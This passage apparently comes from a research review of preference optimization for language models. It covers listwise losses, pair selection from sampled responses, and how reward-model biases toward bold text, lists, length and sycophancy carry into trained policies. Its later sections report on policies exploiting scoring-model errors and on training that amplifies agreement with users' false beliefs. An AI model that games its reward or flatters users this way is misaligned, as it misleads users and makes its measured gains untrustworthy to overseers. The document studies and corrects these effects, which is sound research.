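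Ranking all five responses did no better than ranking only the top two, and hardly better than identifying only the best one. Tang and Feng suggest that longer rankings add noise because the lower-ranked responses are harder to tell apart. Changing the loss on a single pair also improved the raw win rate more than extending the pair to a list.

Splitting a list into equally weighted pairs made DPO worse here, whereas Liu and colleagues found that using all the pairs worked better than sampling one. Zhao, Wang and Yin (2024), in *Ordinal Preference Optimization*, found a result between these two. They trained policies with eight losses, including LiPO's lambda loss, on lists labelled by a single reward model, ArmoRM. Pairing the best response with every other response worked better than pairing it with only the worst, but adding the remaining pairs brought no significant gain. Their own method,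 which optimizes a smoothed version of a search-engine ranking measure over the whole list, did best. They also used other judges, including GPT-4 Turbo, to reduce the risk of favouring policies that had merely overfitted to ArmoRM.

These results suggest that the extra rejected responses matter more than their order. In *AMPO*, Gupta, Madhavan and colleagues (2025) tested which rejected responses to use. They sampled 32 responses per prompt from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, scored them with a Skywork reward model, and trained the policy to prefer the best one to a few others. Using the lowest-scored responses as the rejected ones gave a length-controlled win rate of 50.8% on AlpacaEval 2. Grouping the responses by meaning and rejecting the lowest-scored one from each group gave 52.4%. The difference was larger on Arena-Hard, a set of technical problems, where the first method scored 35.3% and the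 second 39.4%.

Both versions used the same scores, so the difference between them can't come from the scoring model. The grouping used a separate model that represents texts by meaning, so the selection drew on more than the scores. A baseline trained on best-worst pairs reached 47.6% on AlpacaEval 2, but it also used a different loss, SimPO, so the extra rejected responses may not explain the whole gap.

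Some reported gains come from comparisons that don't hold the scoring model fixed. Gupta, Madhavan and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Preference Optimization*, a method first released as SWEPO, trained on the top two and bottom two of five responses. The loss raises the combined weight of the chosen set relative to all four:

−log[ Σ e^s over the chosen responses / Σ e^s over all the responses ].

With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the method's length-controlled win rate was 49.0%, against 40.3% for DPO. But the researchers took the DPO figure from an earlier paper, which predates the Skywork reward model they used to rank their own data. A better reward model could therefore account for much of the 8.7-point lead. When they ran both methods themselves on existing UltraFeedback responses, starting from less developed versions of the models, the lead was 1.5 points for Llama and 1.8 for Mistral-7B.

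Their other comparisons are better controlled. On Mistral-7B, the set-based loss with a quarter of the training data beat DPO with half of it. Since the set-based loss uses four responses per prompt and DPO uses two, both runs trained on the same number of responses. Giving more weight to responses whose scores were far from the average for their prompt raised the length-controlled win rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 49.0% to 52.1%. Like LiPO's ablation, this result suggests that the size of the score gaps is useful for training.

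### Whether the gain is in quality

A list can contain more usable signal than a pair even if much of that signal reflects the scoring model rather than response quality. This may be true of LiPO's results, because Liu and colleagues used the same scoring model to label the data, choose the final policies and measure the results. For each run, they kept the checkpoint, or saved version of the policy, with the highest win rate according to the scoring model, which raises the reported win rates and could favour a checkpoint that exploits the scoring model's mistakes. They say they "assume reliable feedback from reward models", but they also added the judge to guard against such exploitation.

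LiPO-λ's win rate was higher under the scoring model than under the judge, by 22 points on summaries and 45 points on dialogue. Overoptimization does not explain the whole gap, because the policy trained with squared error was the weakest by both measures and still had a gap of 36 points on dialogue. Much of the difference must come from the two evaluators' different standards, including the judge's option to declare a tie. On summaries, the squared-error policy's gap was only 9 points, so overoptimization may explain more of the difference there.

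The judge may also share some of the scoring model's biases. In its instructions for dialogue, all three worked examples pick the longer response, and one explanation gives comprehensiveness as a reason. The examples for summaries are mixed. The judge gave LiPO-λ a larger lead over DPO on dialogue than on summaries, while human raters gave it a larger lead on summaries. A preference for length could explain this difference, although the raters compared the policies with one another and the judge compared each with a reference response.

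The scoring model was also 14 times the size of the small policy, so some of what the policy learned was probably distillation. LiPO can't show how much, because every policy in its main comparison trained on the scoring model's labels rather than directly on the human pairs. The same-data test by Swamy and colleagues, in which the two models were the same size, is better suited to that question. Liu and colleagues also repeated the comparison of losses with an 11-billion-parameter policy. There, LiPO-λ led DPO with the judge by 1.4 points on summaries and 1.0 on dialogue. Human raters chose LiPO-λ's summaries 27% of the time and DPO's 25%.

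Length accounts for much of the gain in Tang and Feng's experiment. Training on the top two responses with the Mallows loss raised Llama's raw win rate by 12.8 points over DPO on one pair, but its length-controlled win rate rose by only 0.7 points. For Gemma-2-9B, the raw win rate rose by 3.7 points and the length-controlled one fell by 2.4. Mistral-7B improved on both measures, by 17.7 and 6.3 points. The extra signal from the list thus pushed at least two of the three models towards longer answers, and in Gemma this outweighed any other improvement.

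Wu, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization*, found a case in which training improved a policy by the reward model's measure but hardly at all by GPT-4's. The policy, Qwen3-8B, generated new responses throughout training, and a fixed reward model ranked them. After training on two responses per prompt, the reward model scored the new policy's answers higher than the original's 67.2% of the time. When GPT-4 compared each policy's answers with the dataset's chosen responses, the new policy won 25.0% of the time and the original won 24.6%. Training on lists of four gave slightly lower results on both measures, at 65.6% and 23.8%.

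To make longer lists more reliable, Wu and colleagues mix the ordinary list-likelihood loss with a small share, ρ, of the loss for the worst possible order:

(1 − ρ) × loss(given order) + ρ × loss(worst order).

The worst order is always the reverse of the policy's current ranking, so it can be found by sorting. The extra term discourages the policy from becoming too confident in any ranking. With ρ = 0.05 and lists of four, the win rate rose to 71.9% as judged by the reward model and to 28.9% as judged by GPT-4. Based on the percentages, the test set appears to have had about 256 prompts. That would give the GPT-4 win rates a standard error of almost three points, so the gain under GPT-4 could be due to chance.

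Wu and colleagues also trained on UltraFeedback lists of four with deliberately wrong labels. They measured how well the policy's ranking of held-out responses agreed with the correct one, using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and averages 0 for unrelated ones. These are the results for Qwen3-8B:

| Training labels | DPO on pairs | List likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.316 | 0.362 |
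| Two closest responses swapped in every list | 0.281 | 0.322 |
| A worse response moved to first place in 40% of lists | 0.302 | 0.321 |
| A worse response moved to first place in every list | 0.039 | 0.103 |

Training on lists worked better than training on pairs throughout, except that a smaller Qwen model gained no advantage from lists when the labels were correct. Mistakes in ordering close responses did little harm even when they affected every list, but consistent mistakes about which response was best removed most of what the policy could learn. A scoring model that strongly overrates one feature makes this more damaging kind of mistake whenever a response with that feature appears in the list.

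## Experiments that vary the number of samples and the pair kept

Drawing more samples per prompt doesn't reliably produce a better policy if the developer keeps only the highest- and lowest-scoring responses. In *Finding the Sweet Spot*, Xiao and colleagues raised the number of samples from 5 to 200 and found that DPO often produced worse policies. The rejected response caused the problem. Other experiments suggest that a good chosen response and a larger set of prompts matter more than the widest possible reward gap between the two responses.

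### Twenty-one ways to choose a pair

Xiao and colleagues tested four policies: a lightly fine-tuned version and an Instruct version of both Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. They scored each policy's responses with ArmoRM, trained the policy on the best-worst pairs, and measured its win rate on AlpacaEval 2. Sampling more responses did not steadily improve win rates. Pukdee and colleagues' theory is consistent with this result, since best-worst pairs become less varied as N rises, but it describes reward models rather than policies.

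To find out which responses were responsible, the researchers treated the scores for each prompt as a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. They marked seven positions on it: the lowest score, μ − 2σ, μ − σ, μ, μ + σ, μ + 2σ and the highest score. Responses from any two positions make a training pair, with the higher-scoring one as the chosen response, so there are 21 pairings. Training each of the four policies on each pairing gave 84 models.

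For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, pairing responses scored near μ + 2σ and μ − 2σ gave a length-controlled win rate of 48.18%, about 3 points above the usual best-worst pair. A pair with a narrow gap gave only 34.63%, so a wide gap helps a lot, but the widest gap isn't best. Taking the rejected response from around μ − 2σ instead of the very bottom mattered most. If scores follow a bell curve, about 2.3% of responses fall below that point, which means skipping the four or five lowest-scored responses in a set of 200.

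The 3-point lead is somewhat uncertain, because a win rate measured on 805 test instructions has a standard error of nearly 2 points and the best of 21 noisy results will look better than it is. The advantage of μ − 2σ over the minimum is better supported than the exact figure, because Xiao and colleagues base it on the results for all four policies.

Their proposed fix keeps the best of all n responses as the chosen one, but the rejected one is the lowest-scoring of five picked at random. Drawing more samples then improves the chosen response without making the rejected one worse. If scores are normally distributed, the worst of five lies on average 1.2 standard deviations below the mean and falls below μ − 2σ about 11% of the time. The worst of 200 lies on average 2.7 standard deviations below the mean and almost always falls below μ − 2σ. With the proposed rule, performance rose steadily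 with the number of samples. The same pattern appeared when the researchers ranked the responses with a second reward model, so it isn't peculiar to ArmoRM.

### Why the lowest-scored response does harm

Xiao and colleagues found that moving the chosen response down from the maximum did not help, and that the fix, which still trains on the top-scored response, worked at large N. The opposite would be expected if a large N let selection exploit the scoring model's mistakes, filling the top of the list with responses that score well for bad reasons.

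Overfitting to trivially bad examples explains the results better. Among 200 samples, one or two may be garbled, cut short or in the wrong language. A policy can learn to separate such a response from a good one just by making such flaws less likely, and the pair then has almost no effect on DPO training.

Such pairs can also harm the policy. The DPO loss depends only on the difference between two log-probability ratios, so a policy can lower it by making both responses less likely, as long as the rejected one falls further. Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, describe this failure in a related method, IPO, which trains towards a fixed gap instead of an ever wider one. The lost probability shifts to other responses, which tended to be very long in their experiments.

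The BoNBoN experiments help to separate faulty training from faulty labels. The researchers drew eight responses per prompt from a Pythia policy with 2.8 billion parameters. They used one reward model both to rank the responses and to judge the trained policies, so the labels were correct by definition. At similar win rates, DPO and IPO still changed response length far more than the researchers' own method, BoNBoN, in some cases nearly doubling it. BoNBoN adds a term that trains the policy to reproduce the best response, which stops that response's probability from falling. Since BoNBoN achieved similar win rates under the same reward model without the extra length, the lengthening came from the loss and not from the ranking.

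*Rethinking DPO* (2025) proposes a similar remedy by changing the loss function. Its bounded loss is less sensitive to the rejected response than DPO's and guarantees a minimum probability for the chosen response. The paper reports better results than DPO across several datasets and model sizes, but it didn't test iterative DPO.

A further complication is that the right strength of training depends on N. Gui and colleagues consider a policy that exactly imitates best-of-n selection. If Q is a response's percentile among the starting policy's samples, the imitating policy multiplies the response's probability by nQⁿ⁻¹. Between the best and worst response, the log of that factor differs by (n − 1)(log Q_best − log Q_worst), and its average is

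(n − 1)(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(n − 1)).

A policy trained on best-worst pairs should aim for this gap, which grows faster than n:

| n | Chance that the best of n outscores a new sample | Target gap |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 66.7% | 1 |
| 5 | 83.3% | 8.3 |
| 8 | 88.9% | 18.1 |
| 64 | 98.5% | 298 |
| 200 | 99.5% | 1,169 |

In IPO, the target gap equals 1/(2β), so the matching β falls from 0.06 at n = 5 to about 0.0004 at n = 200. DPO has no fixed target, but its β probably needs retuning as N changes too. If a developer raises N without retuning β, some of the loss at large N could come from the mismatch.

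Another possibility is that the lowest-scored of 200 responses is a good answer that the reward model badly misjudged. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?*, give an example from a public dataset of ranked samples in which the reward model scored an incorrect answer 6.2 points above the correct one. Training on such a pair teaches the policy to avoid the correct answer.

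The design also doesn't rule out that top-scored responses exploit the reward model. The judge for AlpacaEval 2 is another language model, and it may share the scoring model's biases. For example, ArmoRM favours certain formatting, and if the judge does too, heavily formatted answers will win whether or not people prefer them. Length control corrects only for length, and ranking with a second reward model doesn't help because the judge stays the same. Over a single round of training with N up to 200, top-scored responses did no harm that this judge could detect.

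### The chosen response matters more than the gap

*What Matters in Data for DPO?* varies the chosen and rejected responses separately and adds benchmarks that need no AI judge. The researchers collected responses to each prompt from several models, scored them with a Skywork reward model, and sorted them into five grades from best to worst. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter model from the Tülu 3 project on pairs with different combinations of grades.

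When the rejected response was always the worst, improving the chosen response from the second-lowest grade to the best raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 25.8% to 36.5%. When the chosen response was always the best, replacing the second-best response with the worst as the rejected one raised the win rate only from 33.6% to 36.5%. Better chosen responses also raised accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 61.4% to 64.8%, and on GSM8K from 79.3% to 80.4%. These gains are smaller, but they don't depend on a judge's preferences.

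When the chosen response is better, the gap between it and the rejected response is usually wider too, so the researchers built datasets that change only the quality of the chosen response or only the gap. The chosen scores and gaps in the table are averages based on the reward model's scores.

| What changed | What stayed about the same | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen score, from −5.15 to −2.98 | Gap of about 3.5 | 24.3% to 33.0% |
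| Chosen score, from −6.59 to −3.56 | Gap of about 1.4 | 21.3% to 28.4% |
| Gap, from 1.92 to 3.54 | Chosen score of −2.98 | 31.6% to 33.0% |
| Gap, from 1.34 to 4.51 | Chosen score of −3.56 | 28.4% to 29.2% |

Raising the chosen score was worth 7 to 9 points, and widening the gap about 1. The paper's theory offers a reason. If chosen and rejected responses are independent draws from distributions π_w and π_l, the policy that minimizes the DPO loss is proportional to

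(π_w / π_l)^(1/β) · π₀,

where π₀ is the reference policy. At β = 0.1, the ratio is raised to the tenth power, so a response that is twice as common among the chosen responses as among the rejected ones gains a factor of 1,024. A response that never appears among the chosen ones gets no probability, whatever the rejected set contains. Two sets of rejected responses that differ only in kinds of text that are rare among the chosen ones should therefore give similar policies. *Filtered Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) reaches a compatible conclusion by another route. It argues that a DPO update changes the chosen response's probability more than the rejected one's, and it discards pairs whose chosen response is poor.

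These results may be compatible with Xiao and colleagues' finding about the rejected response, even though rejecting the response with the worst grade gave the highest win rate here. That response was chosen from only a handful per prompt, so it is closer to the worst of five than to the worst of 200. The formula also describes a perfectly trained policy, which one pass over the data may never come close to producing. The quality of the rejected response can matter little within the ordinary range, while an extremely bad one still does damage.

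The two sets of experiments also differ in where the chosen responses come from. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* tested a variant in which the chosen responses are fixed and the current policy generates the rejected ones. When β is small, training on these pairs is nearly the same as imitating the chosen responses, because the rejected responses are random samples from the policy and the updates that make them less likely cancel out on average. This form of DPO reached 37.6% in the test, and plain imitation reached 35.8%.

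Imitation helped much less when the chosen responses came from the policy itself. In *RS-DPO*, Khaki, Li and colleagues (2024) sampled 16 responses per prompt from a fine-tuned Llama-2-7B. Training the model to imitate the top-scored response left its AlpacaEval win rate unchanged at 60.2% on one dataset. Gui and colleagues also saw only marginal gains from imitation. The policy's own best answer is already close to what it normally writes, whereas a good answer from another model can contain something new. On-policy training therefore relies more on the contrast with the rejected response, so choosing that response poorly should do more harm.

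### How wide a gap to keep

Khaki and colleagues also compared rules for choosing pairs from the 16 responses. Their own rule keeps every pair whose score gap exceeds a threshold, so one prompt can yield many pairs or none. These are the results on prompts from Anthropic's helpfulness data. GPT-4 judged both benchmarks, scoring MT-Bench answers out of 10.

| Pairs kept | Number of pairs | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval win rate |
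|---|---|---|---|
| Best and a random other | 10,300 | 5.07 | 70.0% |
| Best and worst | 10,300 | 5.34 | 72.5% |
| All with a gap above 2.2 | 12,795 | 5.44 | 73.8% |
| All with a gap above 1.7 | 32,640 | 5.49 | 74.2% |
| All with a gap above 1.4 | 63,938 | 5.36 | 79.7% |

The win rates have standard errors of about 2.5 points, so the AlpacaEval results don't clearly show whether best-worst or best-random pairs work better. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* cites the two as performing similarly, but best-worst pairs scored higher on MT-Bench for both datasets that Khaki and colleagues used. The threshold rule still led on MT-Bench when the researchers cut its data to an average of one pair per prompt, so the larger number of pairs doesn't explain its lead.

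Lowering the threshold too far can reduce the win rate. On prompts from WebGPT, a set of long-form questions, lowering it from 1.7 to 1.4 doubled the number of pairs but cut the AlpacaEval win rate from 74.9% to 67.6%. Pairs with close reward scores are more often mislabelled, as the Bradley-Terry formula implies.

He, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AIR*, likewise found that moderate gaps work best. A language model scored each response from 0 to 9, and pairs with a gap of 2 or 3 points did best. At similar gaps, high-scoring pairs did better than low-scoring ones, which agrees with the evidence on chosen responses. They recommend scores of at least 8, but with a gap of 2 or more this can apply only to the chosen response, since the rejected one scores at most 7.

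A fixed rule about score gaps ignores what the policy already knows. Huang and colleagues subtract the policy's own gap from the reward model's:

|r(y⁺) − r(y⁻)| − |r̂(y⁺) − r̂(y⁻)|.

Here r is the reward model's score and r̂ is the policy's implicit reward, which in the experiments is β times its average log-probability per token. The measure is high for pairs that the reward model separates clearly and the policy doesn't yet. It is low for easy pairs that the policy already separates, as the overfitting explanation implies it should be. The absolute values also protect against some label errors. In the example of the incorrect answer, the policy preferred the correct one by 5.5. Without the absolute values, the measure would be 6.2 + 5.5 = 11.7, nearly seven times the dataset's average, and the mislabelled pair would look like excellent training data. With them, it is 0.7, below the average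 of about 1.3.

Huang and colleagues used the measure to keep 40% of the pairs in public datasets ranked by ArmoRM. Training on these pairs instead of a random 40% raised the length-controlled win rate by 2.5 points for Llama-3-8B and 6.2 for Gemma-2-9B. Choosing pairs by the reward gap alone also beat random selection, but by less.

*Less is More* (2025) confirms that reward-model gaps and implicit gaps correlate only weakly, but it reaches nearly the opposite conclusion and gives low priority to any pair with a small gap by either measure. The disagreement may be smaller than it looks, because the implicit gaps in *Less is More* come from small models already trained on a sample of the preference data. Those gaps provide a second check on the label, while Huang and colleagues use the untrained policy's gap to measure what the policy still has to learn.

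### More samples or more prompts

A developer with spare compute can draw more responses to the same prompts or collect new prompts, and the evidence favours new prompts. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, going from 10,000 to 20,000 UltraFeedback prompts raised the length-controlled win rate of Llama-3-8B trained with DPO from 29.8% to 42.7%, and that of Gemma-2-9B from 54.0% to 62.6%. Some of this improvement may come from the extra training steps. But *Tulu 3* (2024), the report on the open models mentioned above, also tested repeated prompts. More unique prompts improved DPO, whereas adding pairs of different responses to the same prompts didn't necessarily improve it significantly.

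Adding samples per prompt helps much less than adding prompts. *DCRM* (2025) selects pairs by combining the score gap with a measure of how much the two texts differ. Raising the number of samples from 5 to 8 improved Llama-2-7B-Chat's length-controlled win rate from 22.4% to 23.4%, a change well within the noise. The paper's tentative explanation is that samples from a single model soon run out of variety. Adding samples can also require far more generation. Sampling five responses for each of 10,000 new prompts takes 50,000 responses, while going from 5 to 200 samples on 10,000 existing prompts takes 1.95 million more. Small candidate sets remain in use, as in the *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), which describes best-worst selection from four responses.

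There is less agreement about which prompts to keep. In *R.I.P*, Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) assume that bad prompts produce poor and widely varying responses, so they keep prompts with better rejected responses and smaller gaps between the chosen and rejected responses. For Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct, *R.I.P* reports improvements of 9.4% on AlpacaEval 2 and 8.7% on Arena-Hard over unfiltered data. He and colleagues also got better policies from prompts on which different models' responses scored similarly. Huang and colleagues, however, got better results by favouring prompts with wide gaps.

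A wide gap can mean that the policy sometimes fails at a reasonable request, which is worth correcting, or that the request is unclear and the scores are erratic. The size of the gap alone doesn't distinguish these cases. But bad prompts can't explain Xiao and colleagues' result, because their comparison of rejected responses used the same prompts.

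## Experiments with known biases in the scoring model

Training a policy on a reward model's rankings passes the reward model's biases to the policy, and repeating the ranking on fresh samples strengthens them. The clearest evidence comes from *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024), which deliberately introduced formatting biases into scoring models and found them in the resulting policies. Several remedies reduce such biases, but most require the developer to know what the bias is.

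### Formatting biases in existing reward models

To measure a bias, Zhang and colleagues took responses that contained a format, such as bold text or a list, and removed only the format. Both versions have the same content, so an unbiased reward model should choose each about half the time. The table shows how often several models chose the formatted version. Each rate is based on 200 pairs, with a tie counted as half a win.

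| Model | Bold | List | Emoji | Link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM | 98% | 50.5% | 55% | 27% |
| FsfairX | 95.5% | 68.5% | 15% | 64.5% |
| OffsetBias, a debiased version of FsfairX | 77.5% | 84% | 28% | 62% |
| Skywork-Critic | 99.25% | 88.75% | 97.25% | 75% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 89.5% | 75.75% | 86.75% | 87.25% |

*Finding the Sweet Spot* ranked its samples with ArmoRM and evaluated the trained models on AlpacaEval, whose usual judge is a version of GPT-4. ArmoRM and GPT-4 both strongly favour bold text, so the scoring model and the judge probably shared at least this bias.

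Removing some biases from a reward model can leave others in place or make them worse. OffsetBias is a version of FsfairX retrained on data designed to counter several biases, but not format bias. After retraining, the preference for bold fell, but the preference for lists rose from 68.5% to 84%.

In human votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare anonymous models, the winning responses tended to be longer and to contain more bold text and lists. GPT-4 typically favored these features more strongly than the human voters did. A preference for bold text is clearly an error when it outweighs content. In one example, GPT-4 ranked a more rigorous solution to a trigonometry problem above a plainer one, then reversed the order after the researchers added bold text to the plainer solution.

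### Planting a bias with a few hundred pairs

For the controlled experiment, Zhang and colleagues started with 71,600 comparisons from UltraFeedback and deleted the pairs with bold text or lists. They trained a baseline reward model based on Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the remaining pairs. To plant a bias, they added a small number of pairs with identical content in which only the chosen response had bold text or a list.

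| Planted pairs, as a share of the data | Chooses bold | Chooses lists |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |
| 1.40% | not given | 79.5% |

A share of 0.7% is at most about 500 pairs. Because the responses in each pair differed only in format, these pairs gave the reward model a consistent training signal that the ordinary comparisons did little to counteract.

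Four reward models then ranked responses for training: the baseline, one biased towards bold text, one towards lists, and one towards both. Llama-3-8B-Instruct generated five responses to each of about 59,000 prompts and was trained with DPO on pairs of the best and worst responses. All four resulting policies used bold text and lists more often than the starting policy. The increase also depended on the planted bias, and the bold-biased reward model produced a stronger shift towards bold.

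Selection increased formatting even without training. When the reward model with both biases picked the best of n responses, the share of picks with bold text rose from 42.8% to 51.9% as n grew, and the share with lists rose from 57.1% to 64.4%.

### One pass compared with three rounds

Llama-3-8B-Instruct already used a lot of formatting, so for the next test Zhang and colleagues switched to a less developed version of Llama that almost never used bold. They compared one pass of DPO on 60,000 prompts with three rounds on 20,000 prompts each. Both methods queried the reward model that had both biases the same number of times, but the three-round method sampled new responses from the latest policy before each round. They also trained a policy with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm.

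| Policy | Responses with bold | Responses with lists | Length-controlled win rate, AlpacaEval 2 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 0.4% | 27.0% | 10.2% | 76.9% |
| DPO, one pass | 4.2% | 44.8% | 21.4% | 79.4% |
| DPO, three rounds | 26.9% | 55.6% | 33.1% | 80.5% |
| PPO | 22.7% | 46.9% | 28.8% | 73.6% |

After its first round, the iterative policy used about as much formatting as the policy trained on three times as many pairs in one pass. Sampling new responses from a changed policy therefore added much more bias than training on more pairs from the starting policy.

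One possible explanation is that bold text is rare. If 0.4% of responses had bold, fewer than 2% of candidate sets of five would contain one, by the calculation used earlier for the praise line. If 4.2% had it, about 19% of sets would contain one. The first round thus supplies the bold responses that the second round selects.

Another possible cause is that Zhang and colleagues replaced the reference policy, π₀, after every round, which reset the penalty for moving away from it to zero. A three-round run could therefore move further from the original policy than a single pass could. The experiment doesn't separate this effect from the effect of new samples.

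### What the planted biases prove

After three rounds of DPO, the win rate more than tripled and accuracy on school mathematics rose by 3.6 points, so some of the improvement is probably real. But because the judge favours bold text, we can't tell how much of the higher win rate came from better answers. A developer who saw only the benchmark scores would not know about this bias and would conclude that the training worked well.

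In ordinary data, a reward model may favour responses with lists because those responses are better organized. In these experiments, the two responses in each added pair had identical content, and the reward models otherwise learned from the same data. If a policy trained with the bold-biased model uses more bold than one trained with the baseline, the added pairs are the likely reason.

The baseline's own effect is harder to interpret. Zhang and colleagues conclude from it that deleting formatted training data isn't enough to remove the bias. Some bias toward bold text may have remained, since the baseline's 57.5% is about two standard errors above an even split. But the baseline was almost neutral on lists, at 51%, and its policy still produced more of them. In real samples, responses with lists may also be longer or cover more points, and a reward model can rank them higher for those reasons.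 A test on matched pairs would miss this indirect effect.

The experiments have other limits. All the policies had about 8 billion parameters, and Zhang and colleagues lacked the resources to test larger ones. Bold text and lists are also easy for a policy to produce and for a researcher to count, unlike flattery or false confidence.

The size of the effect also depends on how often the policy already uses the feature. The reward model with both biases favoured bold text and lists about equally, at 83% and 80%, but one pass of DPO raised the share of responses with lists by 18 percentage points and the share with bold text by only 4.

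### When a small tilt grows

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) derives a formula that helps explain this difference. Sycophancy here means agreeing with a user's false belief, but the formula applies to any behaviour that a response either has or lacks.

Let p be the share of the starting policy's responses that have the behaviour. The policy that best balances reward against the penalty for change multiplies the probability of each response by e^(r/β) and rescales, where r is the reward and β the strength of the penalty. Let m₁ be the average of e^(r/β) among responses with the behaviour, and m₀ the average among the others. The new share is

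p′ = p·m₁ / (p·m₁ + (1 − p)·m₀),

and the change is

p′ − p = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / (p·m₁ + (1 − p)·m₀).

The behaviour becomes more common exactly when m₁ is greater than m₀. The factor p(1 − p) makes the change small when the behaviour is very rare or nearly universal.

Suppose a format adds 0.1 to the reward and is otherwise unrelated to it. Between two otherwise equal responses, the reward model would give the formatted one only a 52.5% chance of being better. With β = 0.1, however, the ideal DPO policy multiplies the odds of the format by e, or about 2.7. Lists, which started in 27% of responses, would reach 50%, while bold would rise from 0.37% to only 1%. If the developer resets the reference policy and repeats the process, the odds multiply by 2.7 each round, so bold would appear in about 7% of responses after three rounds. Real DPO only approximates this policy, but the example shows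 how a barely measurable bias can cause a large change in behaviour.

For best-of-N selection, Shapira and colleagues replace e^(r/β) with Q^(N−1), where Q is the response's percentile, as in Gui and colleagues' formula. Selection makes a behaviour more common when the average of Q^(N−1) is higher among responses that have it than among those that don't. As N grows, this average depends increasingly on the top scores.

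The direction of the effect can therefore change with N. Suppose half of a policy's responses agree with a user's mistake and half correct it. The reward model ranks 95% of the agreeing responses below every correction, but ranks the other 5%, which are more charming, above every correction. At N = 5, the selected response agrees with the user only 14% of the time, so a developer who tested the reward model at this N would find that it reduced sycophancy. At N = 64, the selected response agrees 80% of the time, because most candidate sets contain at least one charming response.

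Human comparisons can produce the tilt towards agreement, but a simple majority for agreement isn't enough. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the tilt depends on the average log-odds with which people prefer an agreeing response to a correcting one. Suppose people choose the agreeing response 60% of the time in nine out of ten pairs, but in the tenth it is so bad that they choose the correction 99% of the time. The average log-odds is 0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.60 = −0.09, so the learned reward favours correction on average.

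To measure how often reward models favor agreement with a mistaken user, the researchers took factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them all with public reward models. The agreeing responses had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions.

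They then sampled ordinary responses from a policy and selected the best of N. Sycophancy rose with N on questions with a tilt towards agreement and fell on the others. The researchers had measured the tilt on a different model's responses, so it predicted the effect on text not used to measure it. Most questions had no tilt towards agreement, so the overall effect depends on the mix of questions and on how often the policy agrees in each group. The researchers tested only selection and did not train a policy on the ranked pairs.

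Shapira and colleagues also derive the smallest correction that would stop training from increasing sycophancy. It subtracts β log(m₁/m₀) from the reward of agreeing responses whenever that amount is positive. They didn't test this correction, and it requires a reliable way to detect agreement with a false belief.

### Length, and training a scoring model to ignore it

Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024) tested in *RRM* whether a less biased scoring model leads to a less biased policy. They began with 700,000 public comparisons, in which the longer response was chosen about 60% of the time. A reward model can partly fit such data by measuring length and ignoring the prompt.

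Their method adds comparisons that include responses written for other prompts. If only one of the two responses was written for the prompt, that response wins. If neither was, the label is a tie. Long responses therefore lose to shorter ones when only the shorter one was written for the prompt, so length predicts the label less well. After filtering out examples whose labels the standard reward model already predicted well, the researchers had 2.4 million training examples.

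The standard and robust reward models each ranked five Gemma-2-9B responses per prompt, and DPO trained a policy on pairs of the best and worst responses. The researchers also tested ODIN, an earlier method that separates length from quality.

| Scoring model | Average length in characters | Raw win rate | Length-controlled win rate | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 2,416 | 41.1% | 33.5% | 7.27 |
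| ODIN | 1,559 | 37.1% | 48.3% | 8.39 |
| RRM | 1,723 | 43.3% | 52.5% | 8.31 |

The policy trained with the standard scoring model gave answers that were 40% longer than those of the RRM policy but no more likely to win. Both policies had the same starting point and the same source of responses, so the scoring model accounts for the difference in length. This is direct evidence that a bias in the ranking carries over to the policy and that correcting the scoring model can reduce that bias.

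A larger N didn't make the length bias worse in this case. The standard reward model's picks averaged 3,072 characters when it chose the best of 8 responses and 2,992 when it chose the best of 64. The bell-curve calculation predicts that length rises steadily as N grows, so a real reward model's preference for length may weaken among responses that are already long.

In another test, Liu and colleagues added the opening "Sure, here is the response:" to 10% of the chosen responses in the training data. They trained standard and robust reward models on these data, then added the opening to some candidates at random. The robust model picked fewer candidates with the opening than the standard one did.

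Some of the improvement may come from the larger training set, because the researchers didn't compare RRM with a standard model trained on 2.4 million ordinary comparisons. RRM also lowered accuracy on the reasoning part of RewardBench by about four points, although the overall average rose from 80.6% to 84.2%. The method targets features that are attractive whatever the prompt, but sycophancy depends on what the user believes, so a sycophantic response to another prompt wouldn't expose it.

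### Separating format from quality

Zhang and colleagues tested a two-head reward model that extends ODIN's approach from length to format. One output estimates quality and the other estimates the appeal of the format. During training, their sum has to predict the human choice. An extra loss term pushes the quality output's correlation with the amount of formatting towards zero and raises the format output's correlation with it. A developer can then rank responses by the quality output alone.

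The researchers compared this method with deleting every pair that contained the format. They measured accuracy on parts of RewardBench after removing test pairs that format might have influenced.

| Reward model | Chooses bold | Chooses lists | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 89.0% | 92.5% | 71.4% | 83.1% | 85.1% |
| Formatted pairs deleted | 49.0% | 52.5% | 64.4% | 75.5% | 81.4% |
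| Two heads | 50.5% | 53.0% | 72.8% | 82.9% | 89.7% |

Deletion removed the bias on matched pairs, but it also discarded 57% of the training data and lowered accuracy in every category. The two-head model removed almost as much bias with little or no loss of accuracy.

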